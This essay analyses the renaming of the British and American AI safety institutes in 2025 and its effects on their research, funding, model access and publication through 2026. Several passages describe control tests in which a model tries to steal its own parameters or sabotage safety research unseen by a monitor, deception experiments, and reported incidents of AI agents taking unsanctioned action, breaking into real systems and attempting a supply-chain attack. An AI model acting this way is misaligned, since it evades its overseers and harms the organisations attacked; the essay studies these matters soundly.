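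The staff had a practical reason to find the word "safety" troublesome. Reich said he often worried that people would take the institute for a certification agency, "as if it's putting a stamp of safety on the model". The institute ran a narrow range of tests on specific risks and could not vouch for how a model would behave in ordinary use, which Reich and his colleagues were "always at pains" to explain. A body called a safety institute seems more likely to cause this misunderstanding than one called a centre for standards, but this is an inference from Reich's complaint, and he did not suggest another name.

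An audience member asked Reich about the practice of presenting AI safety as a matter of national security, which the questioner thought had proved more politically stable than the alternatives. Reich said that around 2015 and 2016, well before either institute existed, people who feared that AI might wipe out humanity spoke of "existential risk". He did not think they were very politically astute. They later began to speak of "catastrophic risk" instead, and built demonstrations of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Reich said this worked. Security officials who knew little about AI paid attention to the demonstrations, as they would not have done to a thought experiment about a machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips. Once the officials were interested, later work tended to follow the same path.

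This is the most direct testimony that anyone changed the language of AI safety to win over a powerful audience. But Reich was describing advocates and researchers who wanted to influence the government, and they were changing their language before either institute existed. He could not name anyone who had planned the change, his dates were approximate, and he stressed that he was describing the change without endorsing it. His account may help explain why an institute with "safety" in its name spent so much time on weapons and hacking. Its founders had adopted both the campaigners' original word and the examples that had persuaded officials to listen.

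By March 2025 people were also using the security argument to defend the institute. Reich gave his talk on 11 March, the day after NIST's defenders had made a similar case in their letter to Lutnick. He called the institute's focus on national security "a helpful feature", because the Trump administration had as much reason as the Biden administration to worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks. The institute's remaining staff may well have made the same case to the new administration, but the talk does not show that they did, because Reich had left the government and was speaking to an audience interested in AI safety.

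If they did, the case may have helped the institute survive, but the new name did not come from it. The institute's defenders were talking about security, the late May draft still had "safety", and Lutnick announced "standards". The American change of 2025 therefore looks like a late decision by politicians, made while the institute's supporters were mostly trying to save it. Like the 2026 order, it seems to have come from above, but the evidence is much weaker because no published instruction preceded it and NIST did not explain its compliance in the same way. NIST officials could have proposed "standards" in the last few days, but the only hint of this is a faint one, Lutnick's remark about what his department was great at.

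In his talk, Reich worried more about the dismissal of probationary employees, recent hires whom the government can easily remove. He feared these cuts might "unintentionally disembowel" the institute, and he did not bring up its name.

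## Whether the work changed along with the name

When Peter Kyle renamed the British institute, he said that its work would not change and that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's publications mostly support these statements. It had already been moving away from bias for about a year, which Kyle did not mention, so it had little work on the subject left to drop. It continued its other research on how AI affects people and took on some new subjects.

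### What happened to the work on bias

The institute did study bias at the start. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (9 February 2024) describes an experiment that the institute had presented at the Bletchley summit. Researchers invented teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and asked a language model to act as each teenager's friend and recommend a career. They then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less well off, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian. The researchers chose career advice because differences in it could lead to differences in earnings, a measurable harm.

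The experiment was good, but it needed no secret knowledge, and a university could have run it. The UK government had said in 2023 that the institute would focus on research that universities and companies could not or did not do, so bias was a weak candidate for its research from the beginning. In the same February 2024 document, the institute said that its next studies of social effects would concentrate on psychology and on what people come to believe. When UK AISI set out its testing priorities in October 2024, its examples of social effects were manipulating people's beliefs and the safety of AI advice.

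Bias had not quite disappeared as a topic. The institute opened a grant scheme that month for research on AI's effects across society, probably the one that Meyer found inviting work on social biases. The scheme continued after the renaming, and the institute announced 20 winners two months later, in April 2025.

In May 2025 UK AISI published *Our Research Agenda*, its first research agenda under the new name. The agenda covers six kinds of risk, and bias is not among them. The institute said it gave priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models made worse, and that a government body was best placed to tackle. It still planned to study the advice models give on careers, health and relationships, but it now wanted to know whether the advice left people better or worse off, rather than whether the children of richer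 parents got different advice, as it had before.

So the institute's interest in bias faded under the Conservative government that had put the subject in its remit, well before Donald Trump returned to office. This counts against the idea that the institute gave up bias in 2025 to satisfy a new audience. It counts less against the idea that Kyle wanted to impress one, because he could please people who disliked the subject by publicly renouncing it, and would give up very little since the institute had nearly abandoned it.

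### Research on people and society

The 2023 founding paper listed several social effects for the institute to evaluate. The table shows what happened to the work on each after February 2025, based on the agenda and the list of posts on UK AISI's *Blog*.

| Effect listed in 2023 | Later work |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and persuasion | Large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science* in December 2025 |
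| Psychological effects | Plans to study emotional bonds with chatbots, and a paper in April 2026 on models that flatter their users |
| Damage to democracy and trust | A large study in September 2025 of people who use chatbots for political information |
| Harm to privacy | An international exercise in July 2025 that included tests of whether AI agents leak sensitive information |
| Biased outputs | No post |
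| Systemic discrimination | No post |

Four of the six survived in some form. The most surprising is the political study, which tested whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, because it came out seven months after Kyle said publicly that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. Senator Ted Cruz had attacked NIST partly because its guidance listed misinformation as a risk. An institute avoiding every subject that annoyed American conservatives would probably not have done this study.

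Kyle's promise about speech is otherwise hard to test, because the institute does not appear to have had a programme on speech. He may have meant that the institute would not tell companies what their chatbots could say, in which case measuring what chatbots say is consistent with the promise.

The institute also kept Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist who had been running this research. Hogarth (2024) announced in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that Summerfield would lead the work on societal impacts. UK AISI's *About* page lists him as the institute's research director.

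### Safety research described as security

Most of the institute's work continued, some of it under new descriptions. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* (November 2024) says that it had tested 16 models, with sets of tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. All five subjects were in the agenda six months later. The emphasis on national security also predated the new name. A statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* (May 2024) had promised tests "with an emphasis on national security-related risks".

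"Societal impacts" became two headings, "human influence" and "societal resilience". The institute also gave new reasons for some of this research. One study in the 2025 agenda is a game in which a human or AI detective chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender. The other player is told either to be honest or to lie. In 2023 this would have counted as research on manipulation. The institute now describes such skills as "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control", because a system trying to escape supervision might have to deceive its supervisors. It also expects the research to help address cyberattacks that begin by tricking somebody.

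UK AISI also moved loss of control under the heading of security. In March 2025, a month after the renaming, its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* included loss of control among the "security risks" the institute was working to reduce. The label fits reasonably well, because the institute's control team treats a model as a possible adversary inside an AI company, much as a bank guards against dishonest employees. The team builds imitations of developers' computer systems, gives a model a legitimate task there, and tests whether it can also do something forbidden, such as stealing its own trained parameters or sabotaging safety research, without a monitor noticing. The team hopes to learn from the methods that security specialists already use against human threats.

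The alignment team's work is harder to describe as security, because none of it involves criminals, hostile states or weapons. The team aims to keep AI systems honest as they pass human ability and approach superintelligence. It starts with mathematical proofs that if training converges, the resulting system will have some property such as honesty, and then looks for evidence that real training does converge. In a post about the agenda, the team (as UK AISI) wrote that it knew of no technical safeguard that would stay reliable beyond human-level AI. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 grants for alignment research, bringing the programme's funding to £27 million.

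The institute also kept a method with "safety" in its name, the "safety case", in which engineers set out their reasons and evidence for thinking that a system will not cause unacceptable harm in a particular use. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in the 1960s. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) records that the institute took up safety cases for AI in 2024 and that its researchers have since published several outlines. Feakins, Habli and Morgan think that the AI versions neglect much of what makes the method work elsewhere, because they concentrate on release, whereas an aircraft maker has to justify its decisions from design to scrapping. They also point out that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate, and would find the idea of a "national security safety case" strange.

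The AI Security Institute has kept some of its old vocabulary. In the 2025 agenda it calls itself the largest government team working on "AI safety and security research". On its home page in October 2026, it still said that governments have a role in making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and described itself as the first state-backed body dedicated to that goal.

### New subjects and partners

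Kyle's announcement added some new work. The copy posted by the defence and aerospace trade association ADS, *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), describes a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

The team had a method by May. It worked with other parts of government to write requests for help with crime, some openly criminal and some that could be innocent. One was about how to embezzle money from a company without the auditors noticing. Staff reworded the requests to make a larger set, put them to several models, and had another language model sort the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusal. The institute conceded that the test used only text and single questions, and that it measured whether a model would comply. The test did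 not show whether the answers would make anyone a more successful criminal. The team's later publications covered future crimes, the sexual abuse images and, in early 2026, a method for testing help with fraud and cybercrime.

The founding paper had mentioned "cyber-criminality", but fraud and child abuse images were new to the institute's public work. Working on them is also unlikely to make an institute enemies. A campaigner who wanted more work on discrimination could object to the institute's priorities, but could hardly object to work against fraud or child abuse images.

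The partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory left fewer public traces. The institute's agenda names the laboratory as a partner, but the titles and summaries on its blog don't mention it. The National Cyber Security Centre appears there twice, for work on reporting flaws in safeguards and on how defenders can use AI. Research with a defence laboratory may well be secret, so its absence from the blog proves little. The appointment of Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director was another sign of closer ties with the security world. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the appointment as likely to cement the focus on national security. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, wrote that the institute's mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year, which differs from Kyle's assurance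 that nothing would change.

Societal resilience was also "a new research activity for 2025", in the institute's words. The institute planned to track how widely people and businesses were using AI, and to look for dangers such as overreliance, unreliable answers that damage people's health, unstable markets when many AI agents interact, and failures in essential services that have AI built into them. This work addresses much of the complaint that the Center for AI Policy made on the day of Kyle's speech, that an institute for security would study crimes and ignore breakdowns. The institute had started by gathering data and was some way from preventing such failures, but it had taken up the subject within three months of the renaming.

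### Counting the institute's posts

A rough count of the blog's posts compares the year before 14 February 2025 with the year from that date. Each post belongs to one group, based on the main subject of its title and summary. The last group contains posts that cover several risks at once, discuss AI progress in general, or concern the institute's own affairs, such as partnerships. Some posts have no date, but their position in the list shows which year they belong to.

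| Main subject | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, attacks on models, and safeguards | 2 | 7 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 7 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 5 |
| Methods and tools for testing | 7 | 7 |
| Several risks, general progress, or the institute's affairs | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 33 |

Posts on misuse increased, as one would expect of a body newly named for security, but posts on loss of control increased slightly more, and posts on social effects more than doubled. The table has no posts on bias in either year because the career advice study appeared five days before the first year began.

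The numbers are small, and another person would sort some posts differently. Only one of the three first-year posts on safety cases counts here as loss of control, because the other two were about hacking and about safety cases in general. Counting all three as loss of control would change that row from 1 and 7 to 3 and 7. A young institute also has more partnerships and progress reports to announce than research to publish, so part of the growth in every subject comes from the institute getting older.

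The blog also doesn't cover all of the institute's work, because the institute lists its research papers separately and leaves some work unpublished. The 2025 agenda omits details of the chemistry and biology research, so the tally understates the work on weapons. This secrecy began before the renaming, since the institute was already keeping its test methods confidential in February 2024.

### The rise in models' hacking skills

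In the year after the renaming, the institute published no posts mainly about how well models can hack. Between about March and July 2026, it published eight on models' hacking skills or on how defenders could use those skills. If the word "security" turned the institute towards hacking, the change took about a year to show in its posts.

Advances in the models explain the institute's attention to cyber capabilities better than the change of name does, because any public body testing advanced models would have had to pay attention to them. In spring 2026 UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated attacks with many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. The institute also reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could finish on their own had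 been doubling every few months, at an increasing rate.

The institute would probably have built its "cyber ranges", simulated networks for models to attack, under the old name too. Research takes time, so one could argue that the posts of 2026 resulted from decisions made in 2025. The institute promised the ranges in its May 2025 agenda and published tests on two of them the following year. But it had named hacking as a priority in February 2024, and by May 2025 it already had more than 80 automated cyber tests.

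As AI models became better at hacking, the older worry about control also became more practical. Later in 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its own routine cyber tests. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply chain, the shared code that other people's programs depend on. It classed this as an alignment failure, although a company targeted by such an attack would call it a security breach.

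### The American centre

There is less evidence about what the American body dropped. In 2023 the Commerce Department promised that its institute would help evaluate known harms as well as emerging risks. According to Rob Reich, though, the institute's testing concentrated on weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves, so it may have had little work on bias to drop. The narrowing is clearer in the centre's stated tasks than in its testing. The centre later stopped publishing evaluations, which makes its recent work harder to check. Its new terms for outside partners are separate from the work of its own staff.

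The chemistry benchmark, DualChem, shows that a new name can matter little to a project. Scale AI and the government announced their partnership in February 2025, four months before the centre lost the word "safety", and FedScoop traces the idea back to the company's dealings with the original institute. The government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to begin with. The benchmark came out after the body had taken its third name. Scale kept the questions private because models can learn the answers to a public test. On safeguards, which the institute of 2023 would have called safety, Scale expected models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often, but found no such pattern.

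Testing Chinese models was a clearer addition. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two American models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, still working together under their new names, they assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

The change was in the choice of model, and therefore in how the result is used. A comparison like this helps officials judge how dangerous a foreign model is and also lets them see which country is ahead. The second use fits the task of assessing international competition, which Howard Lutnick gave the centre in 2025.

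The centre's October 2026 guidance returned to a subject that some in the administration had scorned. With the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency, the centre published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents misbehave during training or testing. ExecutiveGov reports that the document covers agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' rules or safeguards. Under the guidance, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

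The UK's founding paper would have classed all of this as loss of control. The American agencies treated it as part of computer security and drew on NIST's existing guide to handling cyber incidents. The White House had recommended this approach in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for NIST to add AI incidents to response teams' existing procedures. Michael Kratsios, who had complained that NIST was running "x-risk evals", could fairly reply that he objected to speculation, and that by October 2026 agents had actually done these things.

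## What the new audiences gave the institutes

If the new names made the institutes more credible to powerful people, those people should have given them something in return, such as money, early access to models, a firmer mandate, or freedom to publish test results. By the start of December 2026 the British institute had done well on most of these counts, although Washington had briefly put its access to new models in doubt. The American centre had a small budget and no permanent director, and it had stopped publishing its evaluations.

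### Money

The American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, called the British institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

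The gap widened on 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget, when the UK government promised the institute another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave the total but no timetable. The pledge was worth a little under $160 million at the exchange rate at the time, or nearly 16 times the American centre's annual allocation.

The technology trade association techUK had asked for the increase in its Budget submission. techUK's *Budget Bytes* called the increase "a welcome win" and praised the institute as "a genuine source of technical expertise and influence". In Carpenter's terms, this is support for the institute's technical reputation, from a group outside government that might complain if ministers cut the budget. techUK may also be acting out of self-interest, since a respected voluntary tester weakens the case for a regulator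 that could compel its members.

The £120 million was part of a package of at least £415 million for AI security. The rest went to a biosecurity programme (£165 million), a centre for finding software vulnerabilities (£70 million) and a national "cyber shield" (£60 million). OpenAI and Anthropic offered the biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits and access. The programme was new, so developers were evidently willing to be generous to a British public body that had not spent years building a reputation.

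Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News reported that OpenAI had been asking American policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Industry therefore wanted a better-funded public tester in both countries, but only the British government had paid for one.

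### Access to unreleased models

In September 2026 the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but acknowledged that it had not received Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, Anthropic said the model was available only to certain American organisations.

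On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. A senior American official said that the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had already finished reviewing the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted the hold as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

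The news came at a bad time for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" between other countries. President Trump had dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

The hold followed from earlier American policy, which had little to do with what American officials thought of the British institute. Trump's June 2026 order had asked developers to let the government test models before other partners received them, and a foreign testing body is presumably one of those partners. The administration had also made Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five senators complained in August about this "ad hoc and unpredictable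 approach", which they feared would push foreign customers towards Chinese models.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request, and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer, since de Zoete had told the committee about it before the first report.

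Diplomacy seems to have ended the hold. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credited lobbying by Narayan. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought ministers and technology executives together. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that when Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

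The British institute's supporters could make interference politically damaging for a British minister, as Carpenter describes, but they had little influence over the White House. Its standing with developers did not help much either, since Anthropic appears to have gone along with the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could end this reliance on developers' goodwill. They want the institute to depend less on privileged access by helping to build a British market in AI testing and by doing more research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents do.

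Access resumed in at least one case. TRT Haber reported that OpenAI had confirmed the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

The American centre has agreements with several developers, and the US government can ask for a model first. But the September request showed that another office, the National Cyber Director's, was deciding when foreign testers could see one. The White House reportedly met its deadline for writing a voluntary testing framework, but by early August it had not disclosed the framework's contents or when companies would start using it.

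### Freedom to publish

Hsiao (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration told the American centre in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. Congress began asking why in August, and in November the centre was still not publishing its research. But it kept issuing guidance for companies and evaluators, and the result of its joint test of Kimi K3 with the British institute became public in July.

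Congress may have trouble getting an answer. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Howard Lutnick in October that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) does not mention the AI centre, so the problem extends well beyond this subject.

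In 2026, the Pentagon office that tests new weapons also removed all its public reports from its website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI tools to assemble detailed profiles of American military weaknesses. Critics noted that the office had also lost about 74% of its staff. Nobody had accused the weapons testers of excessive concern about AI safety, so the AI centre's trouble probably stems partly from a wider distrust of independent testing in this administration.

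The British institute also keeps some results secret, but it publishes a lot about hacking. On 1 December 2026 it released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a study using a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network was better defended than the institute's earlier ranges, and its designers had not planted a route in. Both models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five hours and $50 worth of computing to break into a test that the institute had expected to last for months.

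The National Cyber Security Centre used the result the same week to urge British organisations to strengthen their defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, one of the centre's senior officials, also noted that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards and that the study did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Ministers, companies and journalists could therefore see both the finding and its caveats, and judge the institute's competence.

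The American centre now has no comparable way to show its competence. Carpenter's officials won support by publicising their trials, but a testing body that cannot publish has to rely on accounts of its work from people who may not have seen the results.

### Leadership and standing in government

The American centre lost two directors in 2026. The administration dismissed the first within days of hiring him in April. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would be acting director. Raman was still acting director four months later.

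By then the White House was taking a closer interest in the staff, who had been informally asked to report to one of its offices. Critics feared that the centre might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because an agency can gain influence by losing independence.

It is less clear whether security agencies have taken over the centre's work. The National Cyber Director's office handled the request about British testers. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, according to 24 Ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*. These officials now make many of the decisions around the centre. None of the reports shows another agency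 taking over the centre's tests, and the guidance it recently wrote with security agencies suggests that they still use its expertise.

The centre has more support in Congress. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte thought this was too little and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much the centre needed. The committee's Republican chairman also supported a higher figure. Obernolte withdrew a second proposal, to lift the cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, so a later spending bill would have to provide either sum.

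Obernolte's bill would call the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials CAISI but replaces "standards" with "security", the word Peter Kyle chose in Britain. The committee voted three months before Trump's "Super Intelligence" order, and the White House and Congress have since been moving towards different names for the same office.

The British institute has no law of its own either, but it has the prime minister's attention. On 29 November its two directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of advanced AI. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and the government released de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister.

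The British prime minister also gave the institute new work. Before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, it must publish details of proposed international standards for discussion. He offered its expertise to other countries, and to companies that want independent evaluation of their models. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The press release uses "safety" for much of this, including the proposed agreement among G20 members, so he evidently still finds the word useful even when promoting the Security Institute.

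### Why the two records differ

The table summarises where each body stood by the start of December 2026.

| What the institute might gain | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $80 million a year, plus £120 million promised | $10 million a year |
| Early access to models | By consent, restored after the American hold | By consent, with US government review first |
| Legal mandate | None | A bill approved in committee |
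| Leadership | Two directors | An acting director, after two departures that year |
| Freedom to publish | Regular evaluations of new models | Guidance continues, but evaluations stopped |
| Access to the head of government | Direct advice, published at his request | Informal reporting to a White House office |

Both bodies had moved away from "safety" and emphasised national security in their work, so their vocabulary cannot explain much of the difference. Each government's aims for its institute explain it better.

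Britain does not control the most important AI companies, so an admired testing body gives its ministers something to offer in talks with the United States, other governments or OpenAI. Burnham's ambition to be an honest broker depends on it. The American government has jurisdiction over the developers. The president can meet their chief executives, and the White House can ask them to withhold a model. The government also has large intelligence and defence agencies with their own technical staff. The British institute is therefore harder to replace than the American centre, which in Carpenter's theory makes it harder to overrule.

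The two bodies' origins also mattered. Labour wanted to keep the institute it inherited from the Conservatives, and renaming it may have helped the party treat it as its own. Trump's advisers associated the American body with Biden policies that they disliked. Its new name in 2025 may have helped it survive, but there is no way to know what would have happened under the old name.

This evidence weakens the claim that the new language protected the institutes, though it doesn't refute the claim that reputation protects agencies. The British institute's success resembles that of the Post Office after 1896, when, in Samuel Kernell's account, politicians and officials wanted the same thing. Burnham and the institute both want it to be a prominent testing body. A better test of the institute's autonomy would be a report that embarrassed the government, or a prime minister who wanted to cut the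 institute's budget.

The September hold is the nearest thing to such a test, and it counts somewhat against the idea that Britain dropped "safety" partly to please Washington. Nineteen months after Kyle chose "security", the White House treated the institute as a foreign body that could wait and gave it no exemption. The new name may have improved relations in ways that are not publicly visible.

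The American record fits the theory in a different way. OpenAI admired the centre and a House committee supported it unanimously, but neither prevented the White House from dismissing its director or suppressing its reports. Its supporters cared about it, though apparently not enough to make those decisions politically damaging. Legislators will find it harder to defend the centre if they cannot read its findings.

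### What the incidents of 2026 explain

The institutes would probably have made some of their gains under any name, because AI agents attacked real organisations several times in 2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. In September Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to files on a government health portal. On 22 October, two days before the British government announced the extra £120 million, organisations around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

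British politicians responded quickly. On 4 September Chi Onwurah asked Narayan what the Hugging Face attack meant for the country's "AI safety framework", and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she still treated AI safety as the government's responsibility, whatever the institute was called.

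The £120 million is the gain most likely to have come anyway. Ministers announced it alongside money for cyber defence and biosecurity, and they justified the whole package by citing the danger of attacks. Burnham would probably have taken an interest in the institute anyway too. He spoke to the Liaison Committee days after a cyberattack, apparently carried out with the help of AI tools, had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. An institute that still had "safety" in its name would have been at least as obvious a source of advice on keeping humans in control of AI.

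The incidents explain less of what came earlier, such as developers' promises of access in 2023 and the British agreement with Anthropic. The House bill predates the Hugging Face attack and revives an aim that both parties had supported in 2024, so the incidents and the new name probably had little effect on it. The word "security" is more likely to have contributed to the partnerships with the Home Office and the defence ministry's laboratory, because Kyle announced them together with the name and they involve the audiences it was meant to suit. But the founders had wanted security experts involved since 2023, so the name may only have made these partnerships easier to form.

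The British institute gained more from the incidents than the American centre did. The British government gave its institute more money and more work. The American government asked companies to police themselves, created the Super Intelligence Force and asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks, while the centre's allocation remained at $10 million. The incidents may also have delayed the British institute's access to models. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* linked the September hold to the administration's worries about systems breaking into real computers. But Trump's order asking to see models first dates from June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the British institute might have had to wait anyway.

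## What the institutes lost with their earlier supporters

The British institute did well after its name change, but the change displeased some of the people who had welcomed its creation. If the reputational explanation is right, the institute gave up some of their goodwill to please ministers and security agencies. How much it lost depends on what counts as a loss.

A reputational cost is something useful that an agency loses because an audience thinks less of it. Criticism alone is weak evidence of one, because campaign groups can issue statements easily, journalists ask for them whenever a minister announces something, and a group that objects may still come to meetings. Evidence is stronger when critics give something up, as when a researcher resigns or turns down a grant, or a foreign government stops sharing its results. It would be stronger still if legislators gave the work to a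 rival body, since in Carpenter's theory an agency is safest when nobody else can do its job.

An audience can withdraw only the support it was giving, so a charity that never gave an institute staff, data or money can withdraw little except its good opinion. A loss also counts as reputational only if it follows from the audience's judgement. The dismissals that Rob Reich feared at the American institute in early 2025 would have deprived it of expertise without showing that anyone had lost faith in it.

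### Two different objections

*AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Say's article for UKAuthority, a trade publication on technology in government, quoted Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Birtwistle called addressing national security risks "an essential duty of any government" and described fast action on criminal misuse as laudable. But he objected that the government had left out the harms to people and society that it had previously promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute. He also wanted somebody to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

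Birtwistle cited the International AI Safety Report's finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases. He also had an argument for ministers who cared mainly about growth. According to The Independent, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that public opinion might turn against AI if the government did nothing about such risks.

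He thought the narrower focus was "out of step with what the public wants and expects". Ten days later Peter Kyle told Chi Onwurah that the new name matched public expectations. The two men were probably thinking of different questions, since people can want protection from unfair algorithms and also expect a state laboratory to concentrate on weapons. To settle the matter, a survey would have to ask people about the institute itself, before and after the change.

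Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, warned that if the government stopped asking what data developers used to train their models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies, had a different worry. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who also co-wrote the paper on military AI and safety engineering, focused on the renamed institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. She argued that the most advanced models have security weaknesses that are hard to patch, and that adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate, but feared that it would examine military systems superficially and give them "a clean chit before they are ready". She did not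 mention bias, but wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

Birtwistle wanted the institute to cover more subjects and Khlaaf wanted it to be more independent, so putting "safety" back in the name would have satisfied neither. Khlaaf's criticism would have applied to the AI Safety Institute too, because it had relied on companies' goodwill since 2023.

The new name also failed to please some pro-innovation critics who thought the institute focused too much on danger. Ayesha Bhatti is head of digital policy for the UK and EU at the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). She said Britain should have created an "AI Solutions Institute", a global hub for best practice in putting AI to use. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025),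 she objected that the government was "doubling down" on a narrow set of risks.

### What Ada did next

Neither Birtwistle, in his quoted remarks, nor Khlaaf threatened to stop cooperating with the institute. A break would have done it little harm, because it had given up research on bias and so needed Ada's help less than its founders had expected.

Birtwistle raised the subject again on 29 October 2025, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers that examines whether laws and policies respect human rights. According to the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), he listed signs that the government had turned against regulation. Ministers were rumoured to have delayed consultation on a promised AI bill, and they planned to cut the cost of regulation to business by 25%. A former Amazon executive had become chair of the competition authority, which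 had been investigating the largest AI models. A new data law made it easier to take automated decisions about people without their consent. He mentioned the change at the institute last, and eight months after Kyle's announcement he still called it the AI Safety Institute.

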